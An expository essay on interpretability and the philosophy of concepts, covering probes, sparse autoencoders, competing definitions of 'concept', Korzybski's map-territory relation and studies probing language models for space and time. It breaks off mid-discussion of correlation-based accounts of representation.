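# How learned systems represent concepts: definitions of a concept and the map-territory relation

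## The question, and the definitions of "concept" in use

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Researchers in the field often claim that a network "has" or "represents" a concept, for example that an image classifier has the concept of stripes or that a language model has the concept of Tuesday. In the loosest sense, a concept is whatever lets a system treat many different cases as cases of one kind. More narrowly, a researcher may mean either that she can recover a label from numbers inside the network or that changing those numbers changes what the network does. The first can be true even when the second is false.

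Another question is how a pattern of numbers inside a network represents a day of the week, such as Tuesday. The pattern is distinct from the day, as a map is distinct from the territory it depicts, so something must connect the two. Accounts of concepts differ over what that connection is.

### From an input to an activation

A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It splits the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer adds to these lists in two steps. First, an attention module adds information from other positions in the text, so the list h becomes h + A(h). Then a small sub-network, the multi-layer perceptron, processes each position separately and adds its result, so h becomes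 h + M(h). After the last layer, the model turns the final list into a probability for every possible next token.

The list of numbers at any one layer is an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions, and d is often in the thousands.

Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to humans, so researchers have moved to features, which are candidate units that may be spread over many neurons. They most often look for a feature as a direction in activation space. A separate neuron for each concept would be more convenient, because researchers could then track a concept with a single number. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes such a neuron for "blue". Its value would be large whenever the word "blue" occurs and near zero otherwise, and changing it would push the output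 towards or away from blue things.

Reading a direction means taking its dot product with the activation, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose activations have only three numbers and the direction for Tuesday is (0.6, 0.8, 0). At the word "Tuesday" the activation is (3, 4, 1), so the dot product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 5. At the word "table" the activation is (4, −3, 2), and the dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 + 0 = 0. The direction separates the two words correctly, even though the first neuron is more active at "table" than at "Tuesday". At "Wednesday" the activation is (2, 3, −1), and the dot product is 3.6. With a threshold of 4, only "Tuesday" passes, so this is a direction for Tuesday. With a threshold of 3, "Wednesday" passes too, and it looks more like a direction for weekdays.

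Nobody knows the direction in advance, so researchers train a probe to find it. They collect activations, label each one (about Tuesday, not about Tuesday), and fit a small classifier, usually a linear one, whose weights give the direction. An accurate probe is evidence that the activations contain the information, but poor evidence of anything more. Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property, that later layers may never use the information, and that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well by fitting noise. Researchers can check for this last problem by training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and seeing how much worse it does.

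Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing the activation. In the example, subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the activation (3, 4, 1) leaves (0, 0, 1), whose reading along the direction is zero. If the model then gets worse at continuing sentences about Tuesday, the direction affected its predictions. If it does not, researchers can conclude little, because the network may also carry the same information elsewhere.

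A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained, without labels, to reconstruct activations from a large dictionary of directions, typically many more than d, using only a few at a time. It approximates an activation as h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z, which is mostly zeros, holds the amount of each. The standard version is trained to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries in z. The smaller the error, the more of the variance in the activations the dictionary explains. After training, a person or another model names an entry by looking at the texts that make it large. The researcher therefore starts with directions and has to work out which concepts, if any, they correspond to, rather than starting with a concept and looking for a direction, as with a probe.

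### Five working definitions, applied to Tuesday

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define a concept by supplying labelled examples. To define "striped" for an image classifier, they took a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones, trained a linear classifier to separate the image classifier's activations on the two sets, and kept the vector perpendicular to the boundary, which they named a concept activation vector. As few as 30 pictures could be enough. They then moved the activations of zebra pictures slightly along this vector and recorded the share of pictures for which the "zebra" score went up. Defining "Tuesday" the same way would start with a few dozen sentences about Tuesday.

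Any set of examples, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times with fresh random pictures, and threw out concepts whose scores did not differ reliably from one half. This screens out meaningless sets, but not sets whose members share something the user overlooked. When they trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes. Similarly, if the sentences about Tuesday all came from news reports, the vector might represent news as much as Tuesday.

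Another definition treats a concept as a function that maps inputs, or parts of inputs, to fixed classes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used it in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* to test whether an agent that plays Sokoban plans ahead. In this game, the agent must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. One concept assigns each square "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never", according to the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted these classes far better than probes on the raw board, so the probes were not simply computing the classes from the board. When the researchers altered the activations, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

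Under this definition, Tuesday is one value of the concept "day of the week", not a concept itself. The concept assigns each passage one of seven days or none. A graded variant gives every input a number instead of a class. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), for example, defines a concept as a function that assigns each image a probability. The value does not have to be visible in the input. In Sokoban, a square's class depends on what happens in the rest of the game.

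Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances and contexts, whether or not people have a name for it. Their example is "bank". The word can mean a lender or the side of a river, depending on context, but the concept of a financial institution should stay the same wherever it appears. Likewise, the concept of Tuesday should be present in "Tuesday", "mardi" and "the day after Monday", but absent from the song title "Ruby Tuesday". They distinguish a concept from a feature, which they define as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence or expression of the concept and causally affects it. Their definition of a concept is probably close to what most researchers have in mind, but it lacks a test for sameness. It assumes we can already tell when two occurrences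 carry the same information, which is much of what we wanted a definition of "concept" to settle.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, begin with the text and not with the network. They model a passage x and its next token y as the products of hidden discrete variables c, which they identify with human-interpretable concepts:

p(x, y) = Σ p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c), summed over every setting of c.

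One hidden variable might be the day under discussion, with Tuesday among its values. The passage "On the day after Monday we" makes that value likely although the word never occurs. Their theorem concerns an idealised network that predicts the next token perfectly. Its activations f(x) come out close to a linear function of the log-probabilities of the hidden settings given the passage:

f(x) ≈ A log p(c | x) + b.

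The proof relies mainly on the assumptions that the passage and the next token together nearly determine the hidden variables and that the vocabulary is varied enough. Where the theorem applies, it helps explain why dot products work as well as they do. For example, a suitable dot product could track the log of the odds between two days, which is about 2.2 when Tuesday is nine times as likely as Wednesday and 0 when the two are equally likely. Liu and colleagues report results consistent with the theorem on simulated data and on three families of language models, but the true hidden variables are known only for the simulated data.

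*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest definition, that a concept is a set of data points. Zhang, Lin and colleagues say the literature lacks a precise definition, and they choose a class-nominalist view, on which a concept is the collection of its instances, over a Platonic view, on which it exists independently of them. They do so because the class-nominalist view matches current practice, in which people name an SAE neuron by looking at the examples that activate it. On this definition, the concept of Tuesday is the set of activations that passages about Tuesday produce, and a network has learned it to the extent that some neuron, or some group of neurons active together, is active on that set. The inputs that activate a neuron also form a set, so every neuron has its own concept by definition.

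Defining a concept as a set is precise, but sets with the same members are the same set. If every passage about Tuesday in the data were also about the weekly staff meeting, and vice versa, Tuesday and the staff meeting would be one concept.

| Definition of a concept | What "Tuesday" is | When a network has it |
|---|---|---|
| A user's set of examples (Kim and colleagues) | Sentences about Tuesday, set against random sentences | A direction separates the two groups, and moving along it reliably changes an output |
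| A function from inputs to classes (Bush and colleagues) | One value of "day of the week" | A linear probe on the activations gives the right day, and does much better than a probe on the raw input |
| A reusable unit of information (Barez and colleagues) | What "Tuesday", "mardi" and "the day after Monday" have in common | Some feature predicts that information and affects its expression |
| A hidden variable behind the text (Liu and colleagues) | One value of "day under discussion" | Activations are close to a linear function of the log-probabilities of the values |
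| A set of data points (Zhang and colleagues) | All activations from passages about Tuesday | A neuron or group of neurons is active on that set and, in the stricter versions, on nothing else |

If a network's fifth layer clearly encodes the day of the week but no later layer uses it, a probe would find the day there, and a neuron might match the human-defined set perfectly. But nudging those activations would not change the output, so the network would fail the sensitivity test of Kim and colleagues and would have no feature for Tuesday as Barez and colleagues define it. Bush and colleagues followed probing with intervention for this reason. The definitions also differ on whether people choose the concepts. When concepts are defined by examples, functions or human-defined sets, a person chooses the categories and tests the network against them. If concepts are hidden variables behind the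 text, the categories existed before anyone labelled them, and a researcher's list of them could be wrong.

### What philosophers mean by a concept

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* describes three main philosophical views of what sort of thing a concept is. The first is that a concept is a mental representation, something like a word in the head from which thoughts are built. The second is that it is an ability, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw inferences about them. The third is that it is what Gottlob Frege called a sense, an abstract way of presenting a thing, as "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" present the same man in two ways. Interpretability researchers who talk about directions are closest to the first view. When they talk about what a network can classify, they move towards the second, often without saying so.

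On any of these views, it helps to distinguish the physical state that does the representing, which philosophers call the vehicle, from what it represents, which they call the content. In the arithmetic above, the vehicle is an activation with a value of 5 along a certain direction, and the content is Tuesday. The vehicle has properties that Tuesday lacks, since its direction is at an angle to other directions and it can occur any number of times in an afternoon. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke, who favours the Fregean view, argues that the same concept can have different mental representations in different people. If he is right, two networks could share the concept of Tuesday without having any direction in common.

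A separate debate concerns what is inside a concept, and here there are four classic positions.

The classical theory holds that a concept is a definition. BACHELOR (philosophers write concepts in capitals) consists of UNMARRIED and MAN, and a thing falls under it if and only if both apply. The theory is elegant because the same parts explain how people learn a concept, how they apply it and what it refers to. But hardly any definitions hold up. Margolis and Laurence (2003), in *Concepts*, ask whether the Pope, an unmarried man, is a bachelor, and recall that Edmund Gettier's counterexamples refuted the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Definitions also don't explain the robust psychological finding that people rate robins as more typical birds than chickens and are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird.

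Prototype theory holds that a concept encodes properties its instances tend to have, and that a thing belongs if it has enough of them. This accounts well for the finding that people judge robins to be more typical birds than chickens, since robins have more of the properties birds tend to have. But resemblance is a poor guide to membership in other cases. A woman can have grey hair and glasses without being a grandmother, and many grandmothers have neither. Most people, including children, judge that a dog surgically altered to look like a raccoon is still a dog.

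The theory theory predicts that last judgement. On this view, a concept gets its content from its role in a body of beliefs, much as a scientific term does from its role in a theory, and people believe that what makes a dog a dog lies beneath its outward appearance. The view has trouble explaining how a concept stays the same across people with different beliefs. If content depends on surrounding beliefs, then someone who thinks the plague is a divine punishment has a different concept of plague from a doctor, and the two cannot even disagree about its cause. Margolis and Laurence bring a related objection against Paul Churchland, who took the content of an activation pattern in a neural network to depend partly on its position relative to other patterns. They argue that position alone doesn't explain why a given point stands for a face rather than something else. To explain this, Churchland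 has to appeal to causal links with the world, and then those links alone seem to determine the content.

Conceptual atomists hold that most concepts that correspond to single words have no internal structure, and that a concept is about dogs because it stands in the right causal or historical relation to dogs. It follows that a concept can be stable across people, since two people with very different beliefs about dogs can stand in the same relation to them. But the view also makes it hard to see how a concept could explain anything about typicality or inference.

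Some philosophers conclude that each theory of concepts is partly right. Margolis and Laurence distinguish several kinds of conceptual structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of this pluralism in which a concept has an atomic core that determines what it refers to, with a prototype attached for quick sorting and a theory attached for reflection. Edouard Machery argues that prototypes, theories and the other proposed structures have too little in common to form a single kind, so psychology should drop the notion of a concept. His conclusion is contested, but it would still be rash to assume that a network's concept of Tuesday, if it has one, must be a single thing in a single place.

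### Four demands on an account

These definitions give four requirements for a concept. It should sort cases, it should represent something and be able to misrepresent it, there should be a fact about which concept it is, and it should combine with other concepts.

At a minimum, a system that has a concept should be able to sort instances of it from everything else. Even a feature that seems to represent a concept can fail to do this. Barez and colleagues describe an SAE feature that appears to stand for words beginning with S but fails to activate on "short", because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed part of its direction. Anyone who named the feature from its strongest examples would miss the gap. It is less clear how strict the sorting requirement should be, since people also hesitate over borderline cases and we don't usually say that they lack the concept.

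Aboutness is a stricter requirement. Someone who glimpses a fox on a dark night and takes it for a dog has a false thought about a dog, and an account of concepts must allow for such errors. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing with an old tradition that explains representation through information, in the sense in which smoke carries information about fire. In Fred Dretske's version, a state carries the information that it is Tuesday only if it is Tuesday. If representing were only that, no state could misrepresent. Defining a concept as a set of inputs raises a similar worry, because a neuron cannot misclassify an input relative to the set of inputs that activate it. Zhang and colleagues can speak of errors only because they compare that set with one that a human defined.

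Researchers disagree about whether a test for representation should include the possibility of error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding, who includes it on the ground that misrepresentation should explain a system's failures as representation explains its successes. The paper leaves it out, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. The dispute is about what a researcher must check before saying that a network represents something, and it doesn't imply that a network's representations are always correct.

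According to *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026), many existing methods do not reliably recover a unique, canonical set of features. This matters when a researcher edits a concept by translating the activation into concepts, changing one and translating back. If two translations fit the activations equally well, increasing "Tuesday" could mean either of two different changes to the network. Such ambiguity is not rare. Barez and colleagues report that when researchers train the same kind of SAE on the same data and vary only the random seed, often fewer than half of the features stay the same, although frequent and clear ones tend to persist. Different sets of features may all be accurate, as different maps of one city can be, but then finding a feature is not enough to show that the network, rather than the method, divides things up that way.

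The last demand, that concepts combine, did the most damage to prototype theories. People can think an unbounded number of thoughts, and the standard explanation is that they build complex concepts out of simpler ones. Prototypes are hard to combine this way. A typical pet is a dog or a cat and a typical fish is something like a trout, but a typical pet fish is small and brightly coloured, which can't be predicted from the first two prototypes. Sets do better in simple cases, since the rainy Tuesdays are the overlap between the rainy days and the Tuesdays. "Next Tuesday" is harder, because there is no set of next things for the Tuesdays to overlap with. Someone who has the concept of Tuesday can also infer "tomorrow is Wednesday" from "today is Tuesday". A probe could score perfectly on every sentence in its test set without being tested on that inference.

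## Maps and territories: which map, of what

### Korzybski's map and Bateson's reply

People who compare representations to maps are usually repeating Alfred Korzybski, a Polish-American engineer and independent philosopher. The essay *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* reprints the relevant passages. In a 1931 lecture and a 1933 book, Korzybski imagined a map that shows Dresden, Paris and Warsaw in that order from west to east, when the real order is Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. The map includes all three cities but puts them in the wrong order, so a traveller using it to get from Paris to Dresden would go west instead of east. Korzybski concluded that a map is not the territory, but that a correct map is useful because its structure is similar to the territory's.

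The mathematician Eric Temple Bell, in a book that also appeared in 1933, gave "similar structure" an exact sense. Pair each thing in the territory with its own mark on the map, and write f(a) for the mark that goes with a. Take a relation R among the things and a relation S among the marks. The map has the same structure as the territory, as far as R and S are concerned, if

R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

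Bell's example pairs men with numbers so that one man is older than another exactly when his number is greater. "Older than" and "greater than" are still different relations, and the pairing doesn't show that the men are numbers.

The map-territory analogy implies that a representation is distinct from what it represents. It also implies that the parts of the representation preserve some relations among the things represented, but it doesn't settle which ones. A map that shows Warsaw, Dresden and Paris from left to right preserves the fact that Dresden lies between the other two, but it gets east and west wrong unless the reader knows that left means east. Whether two structures are similar therefore depends on which relation we pick and on the rule for reading the map. The analogy also leaves open who or what reads the map, and whether a pattern that matched Europe by accident would represent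 Europe.

*Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* argues that Korzybski treats a map sometimes as a whole language and sometimes as a single text written in it. It is easy to make a similar mistake with neural networks. The activation that a language model computes at the word "Dresden" is at most a dot on a map. Only the arrangement of many activations, at the names of many cities, could have the structure of Europe. The paper also describes how S. I. Hayakawa, who popularised Korzybski's ideas in 1939, kept the warning that the map is not the territory but dropped the requirement that the two have similar structure. Without that requirement, applying the slogan to a language model makes only the obvious point that activations aren't cities.

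The anthropologist Gregory Bateson (1970) argued in *Form, Substance, and Difference* that only differences in the territory, such as those in altitude, vegetation or population, get onto the map. A uniform territory would leave nothing on the map except its boundary. Even a piece of chalk contains endless differences, so an observer takes up only a few. Bateson called the elementary unit of information "a difference which makes a difference". An absence can also be such a difference, since a letter you don't write can get an angry reply.

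Bateson then asked what the territory is. A surveyor draws a paper map from what reached her eye or her measuring stick, but that was already a representation, and asking what it represents leads to yet another representation. He concluded that the territory never enters the mental world, which consists of maps of maps. This seems too strong, because a long chain of maps can still depend on the territory. If a hill had been higher, the surveyor's readings and contour lines would have been different. A footnote to the lecture has a more useful version, in which the state before each step in the chain is a "territory" and the state after it is a "map". The same thing can then be a map in one step and territory in another, as when an encyclopedia article is a map of France and part of the territory for a language model.

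### Four layers between a city and a claim about a network

A published claim about how a language model represents Paris involves four layers: the world, the text, the network and the researcher's description. Each layer after the first is a map of the one before it. The city lies at about 49 degrees north. People write about it, sometimes giving its coordinates but far more often mentioning the Seine, Lyon or the train to Brussels. Training adjusts a network until it predicts such text well, and the network then computes an activation at the word "Paris". A researcher fits a probe to activations like this one and writes that the model represents latitude.

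Errors can enter at any step. If most texts put a village on the wrong bank of a river, a network that does the same represents the texts accurately but misplaces the village. If the texts are right but the network mixes up two villages with the same name, it is wrong about both the texts and the world. If a researcher labels a direction "latitude" when it tracks how cold a place is, the mistake is in her label, and the network may have represented everything correctly.

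Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, discusses a mistake researchers might make. A method called network dissection compares the image regions that most strongly activate a neuron with regions labelled by concept. Its inventors reported that a network trained to classify scenes had learned the concept "airplane" while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. Räz objects that where we see a plane, the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars, since both descriptions fit the same region. The method also chooses from a fixed list of concepts, so it can report a good match even when the right concept isn't on the list. A person who inspects the regions isn't limited to the list, but still has to guess which description fits what the network detects.

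### Did the network or the probe draw the map?

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models that Meta released that year. They ran 39,585 place names through each model, from "Los Angeles" to "Caspian Sea", and saved the activation at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which picks the weights W that minimise

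‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Here A has one row of activations for each place, Y has the true latitudes and longitudes, and the λ term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise.

They scored the probe on places it had not seen, using R², the share of the variance in the true coordinates that the predictions explain. The model with 7 billion parameters reached 0.88 and the one with 70 billion reached 0.91. Even at 0.91, the typical error is about 30 per cent of the spread of the coordinates, because the square root of the unexplained 0.09 is 0.3. The largest model scored 0.86 on a separate set of places in the United States, but only 0.36 on places in New York City, many of which are obscure. A more flexible, non-linear probe did little better.

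Gurnee and Tegmark explain how a high score could mislead. Suppose the network records only which country a place is in, with one direction for each country. A probe can then give each direction a weight equal to that country's average latitude. It would predict 46.1 for Paris (48.9) and Marseille (43.3); about 60.2 for Oslo (59.9) and Bergen (60.4); and about 38.4 for Sapporo (43.1) and Fukuoka (33.6). The squared errors add up to about 61, against 549 if we guessed the overall average every time, so R² is 1 − 61/549, or 0.89. This is about as high as Llama's score, even though the network in the example has no information about north and south and the probe got all of it from the labels.

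To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark withheld one country at a time from the probe's training. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location, so 0 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.07 when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 0.16 when it had not, which is still far better than chance. In plots, the withheld countries appeared in roughly the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. When they withheld boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, not much better than guessing.

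They took these results as weak evidence that the network has learned spatial features and that the probe memorises how to convert the network's coordinates into human ones. They conceded that membership features could produce the same pattern if the groups cut across national borders. For example, a direction for "Scandinavian" would help a probe trained only on Sweden and Denmark to place Norway.

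Gurnee and Tegmark also found single neurons whose weights point in a direction similar to the probe's and whose activations track location or date. Nobody trained these neurons on coordinates, although the researchers used the labelled probe to find them. In the 7-billion-parameter model, one neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The researchers set this activation to different values while the model completed sentences saying that a given work "was written in 19", and this could change the model's predicted decade. Unlike a probe's R², this is evidence that the model uses the information.

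*More than Correlation* (2023) makes a stronger claim, but its evidence is weaker. It reports that probes on two other language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, also had low error when trained with an objective based on geographical distance, and takes this as a sign that the models had learned the world's geometry as well as coordinates. But the researchers trained the probes on the true distances, as Gurnee and Tegmark had done with the true coordinates, so these probes could also have learned the geometry from their labels.

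Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of the map can be recovered without a language model. Static word vectors give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that tend to occur near it. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name and fitted the same kind of probe to Gurnee and Tegmark's places. R² was between 0.50 and 0.59, so word associations alone account for at least half of the variance. Llama did better than the static vectors mostly by putting places in the right country. Every representation ordered places poorly within countries, which closely resembles the example with the six cities.

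Averaged word vectors cannot distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, so Barenholtz also tried vectors trained on Wikipedia's links, with one fixed vector for each article. These matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama on the years in which historical figures died, and on coordinates they matched Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model that Gurnee and Tegmark had also probed.

Llama may still have a map. Static vectors are learned from text, which contains geographic information because people describe neighbouring places in similar terms. Researchers recovered the relative locations of cities from word statistics as early as 2009. Barenholtz shows that much of the map is already in the text, and that a probe's success does not measure how much the network has added. Barenholtz also sets aside causal findings, so the result with the time neuron stands.

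*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyzes Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a probe that assumes less about the network's own coordinates. The original probes looked for a direction along which the reading rises linearly with the date. The newer probe fits smooth functions of the date together with linear predictions of those functions from the activations, so the network's scale for time can differ from the calendar's. It recovers a curve in the activations of the 7-billion-parameter Llama for 29,503 works released between 1950 and 2020, and it looks for the equivalent surface for 17,381 places in the mainland United States. The method needs the true dates and locations, so the researcher still supplies part of the map.

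On this evidence, the people who wrote the text supplied much of the coarse geography. The network identified which place a name refers to, and the probe added the grid of latitude and longitude. It is still unclear whether the network also has a finer map of its own. One could test this by shifting the activation for Lyon northwards and checking whether the model's answers about distances and neighbouring cities change accordingly. Correct answers alone wouldn't show that it has such a map, since a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan can give good directions without a coherent street map.

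### Who reads the map

Neuroscientists have faced this problem for longer. In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman proposed that rats navigate with a "cognitive map". Researchers later discovered place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal enters a particular spot, and many researchers now treat these cells as part of such a map. In *Are Neurocognitive Representations 'Small Cakes'?*, Guest and Martin argue that the cognitive map explains much less than it seems to.

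A paper map only helps someone who can read it. If the brain contains a map, something must work out where the animal is on it and plan a route, but the map was supposed to explain how the animal finds its way. An inner reader with that ability would need its own explanation, and so on without end. The paper's title alludes to Fred Dretske's remark that a recipe for a cake can't have a cake among its ingredients, not even a small one. If nothing in the brain reads the map, the map does nothing there, and only the scientist reads it. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie similarly complained in 1935 that charts do not control the movements of a ship.

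Guest and Martin are also unimpressed by the usual evidence for such maps, which consists of correlations between brain recordings and features of a task, such as the positions of landmarks. The temperature and moisture of a brick in an outside wall correlate with the weather, but it would be absurd to conclude that the brick represents the weather. The experimenter also built the spatial structure into the task, so finding it in the recordings shows at most that a map is possible. It does not show how the brain would make or use one. Guest and Martin extend the warning to artificial intelligence, where they think models often get credit for work that people do through labels and feedback. A latitude probe fits this description well, since the researchers supply the coordinates, fit the weights and read the result.

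The regress can be stopped, however, if the reader is much simpler than the ability we want to explain. Suppose that a later layer makes the word "French" more likely whenever the reading along some direction passes a threshold. That layer uses the reading without needing to understand maps. Guest and Martin would allow an answer of this kind, since they ask for an account of the computations in which the representing state takes part, and complain that theories of the cognitive map have yet to give one. The brick is also a poor comparison for some of the results on language models, because its temperature doesn't affect anything the brick does, whereas changing Llama's time neuron could change the dates the model predicted. Their criticism is damaging to probing on its own, but much less so to studies like the one on Sokoban, which followed probing with intervention.

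### Whether the concepts are in the network at all

A more radical argument is that researchers are looking in the wrong place. On this view, the world is a few large processes that break up into ever smaller fragments, or shards.

1. To understand something, we have to look at the larger process that gave rise to it. A king makes sense as a product of the contact between farmers and the bandits who prey on them. His molecules contain very little information about this, and it is spread so thinly that we would lose it by overlooking a small fraction of them.
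2. These processes reach a language model only in fragments, such as a chronicle, a tax record, or a few sentences from a historian who had put other fragments together.
3. During training, each fragment leaves its own trace on the network. Nothing forces the traces of one process to gather in one place, either in the weights or in the activations.
4. The network can still be useful on the subject of kings, because many independent traces work together. But no simple part of it corresponds to the concept.
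5. Studying weights and activations is therefore close to hopeless, and researchers should study how the data and the world beyond it shape the network.

Much depends on what "king" means here, and the argument distinguishes four things.

| What "king" can mean | What a language model has, according to the argument |
|---|---|
| The root cause of kings, in conflicts between farmers and bandits | Possibly a direction for text about such conflicts, but only as disconnected events, too shallow for the rest to follow from them |
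| The whole of kings, including their effects on a kingdom | Nothing, apart from superficial representations of phrases about it |
| The material manifestation of a king, down to his molecules | Some knowledge, but doubtfully a representation, because text spreads the description over many tokens |
| The symbols for kings, such as the word "king" | A representation, without doubt |

On this view, an SAE entry that is active on passages about kings stands for the symbol "king". A researcher who takes it to stand for the king himself has confused two of the four layers, the text and the world.

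The third premise is the weakest. If "one place" means one weight or one neuron, most interpretability researchers would accept the premise but reply that we need to divide up the network differently. In the earlier example, the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) for Tuesday was spread over two neurons, but if we rotate the axes so that one lies along that direction, Tuesday becomes a single number again. Similarly, some description of the weights may match the steps of the algorithm the network has learned, even if it doesn't line up with any neuron or layer. Defenders of the argument answer that a model produces text by feeding its own output back in, so much of the algorithm runs outside any single pass through the network. That is a good reason to study more than single passes, but it is a separate point from the claim that traces are scattered.

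The step from "scattered" to "hopeless" is also doubtful. Neuroscientists learn things about brains although few functions are confined to a single cell. Similarly, few sentences in a language model's training text mention latitude, and the evidence for it is scattered over millions of remarks about food, weather and neighbouring towns, but a linear probe can still recover much of this information. A defender of this step could fairly respond that the probe had to be trained on known latitudes.

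A historian has a concept of a king without holding every consequence of monarchy in her mind at once, and a map of France is no worse for leaving out most of the country. I think people expect too much of a representation when they fault networks for not capturing everything about kings.

There is reason to expect some concentration in activations. The role of a king matters in some situations, such as a dispute over taxes, and hardly at all in others, such as a description of the tide coming in. Many different predictions depend on telling these situations apart. Training should favour a shared upstream feature, because a network that makes the distinction once and reuses the result doesn't have to maintain many incomplete copies of it. Supporters of this reply accept that the weights may be scattered, but they cite SAEs, which find features in activations that affect predictions. In Pythia-70M,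 a very small language model, removing a feature for gender changed the probabilities of pronouns.

Defenders of the argument say that such a feature represents words rather than reality. A network with a concept of gender, rather than just a pattern of pronoun use, should connect gender with facts about biology, such as the difference in size between eggs and sperm. Large models can explain that connection when asked, so they have the information in some form. The dispute is over whether they use the same internal feature for both pronouns and biology. An experimenter could test this by changing the feature that affects pronouns in a large model and seeing whether its answers about biology also change. Comparing separately trained networks would help too, because independent traces would be unlikely to resemble each other.

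## What makes an internal state represent one thing rather than another

If a researcher finds a state in a network that responds to passages about kings, she still has to explain why it represents kings rather than the word "king", powerful men or old-fashioned English. One answer is that the state belongs to a structure that resembles part of the world. Other answers appeal to what the state correlates with, what it does, how it came about, or how useful it is to someone.

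### Resemblance of structure

Korzybski thought that a good map has a structure similar to its territory's. The mathematician Max Newman had already argued that such similarity establishes very little on its own. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman criticised Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the unperceived world. On Russell's view, we know that world roughly as a blind man knows a picture that someone has described to him.

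Newman defined sameness of structure much as Bell later did, and illustrated it with a map that has a dot for each person in a group and a line between any two who know each other. The map has the same structure as the group, although knowing someone is nothing like being joined by a line.

The trouble is that a relation, as Russell defined it, is only a set of pairs. Among Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, "west of" is the set

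{(Paris, Dresden), (Paris, Warsaw), (Dresden, Warsaw)}.

The set {(spoon, pebble), (spoon, stamp), (pebble, stamp)} is also a relation, and it has the same structure as "west of". We can construct such a relation for any structure. Given a relation R on some objects, we pair them one-to-one with equally many other objects by a function f, and define S to hold between f(a) and f(b) exactly when R holds between a and b. S then has the same structure as R. So if all we know is that some relation gives the physical world a certain structure, we know only how many things the world contains.

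A version of the same problem arises with probes. Suppose a researcher has activations for ten cities, each a list of 4,000 numbers, and looks for a direction w and a constant b such that w · h + b gives each city's longitude. She has ten equations and 4,001 unknowns, so she will find an exact solution unless the ten points lie in some special arrangement. The same is true if she replaces the longitudes with the cities' rainfall or ten random numbers. A direction that lines the cities up from west to east is no evidence of a map if she used their longitudes to choose it. So it matters that Gurnee and Tegmark scored their probes on places not used to fit them. Once the direction is fixed, the chance that it puts ten new cities in the right order by luck is one in 3,628,800.

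Newman concluded that structure is informative only when we say which relation it is the structure of. Russell could not do so without claiming to know more than structure. In *Structuralism, Empiricism, and Newman's Objection*, Bueno and Meier (2019) accept the formal result and give up pure structuralism. They require a theory to state what its objects are (particles, genes or markets, for example) and which physical relations hold among them. We can always use set theory to define a relation with the right structure, but defining it doesn't make it physical.

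In a network, the obvious relations to require are the ones the network uses. Later layers take dot products between activations and fixed weights. If the order of the cities along some direction changes what those layers compute, that order is a fact about the network, unlike the relation between the spoon and the pebble, which we invented.

This reply answers the charge of triviality but leaves open what the structure is a structure of. *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* distinguishes two readings of Russell. If we know only that some suitable relation exists, we know only something about how many objects there are. If we know the structure of particular relations, we know much more, but still not which objects stand in them. Newman mentions a society of four people in which each knows exactly two of the others, so the acquaintances form a ring. The four seasons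 also form a ring, since each borders two others. A network with four states that moves only between neighbouring states could be modelling either, so something besides structure has to connect its states to the seasons rather than the people.

### Correlation

The usual answer is that a state represents what it correlates with. A state would represent winter, for example, because it tends to occur in winter or when the network processes a text about winter. But correlation is very common, and even a brick's temperature varies with the weather. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that a system's states can have high mutual information with something in its environment, meaning that they greatly reduce our uncertainty about it, without any of them representing it. For a state to represent something in the paper's sense, later processing must also be sensitive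 to what the state is about.

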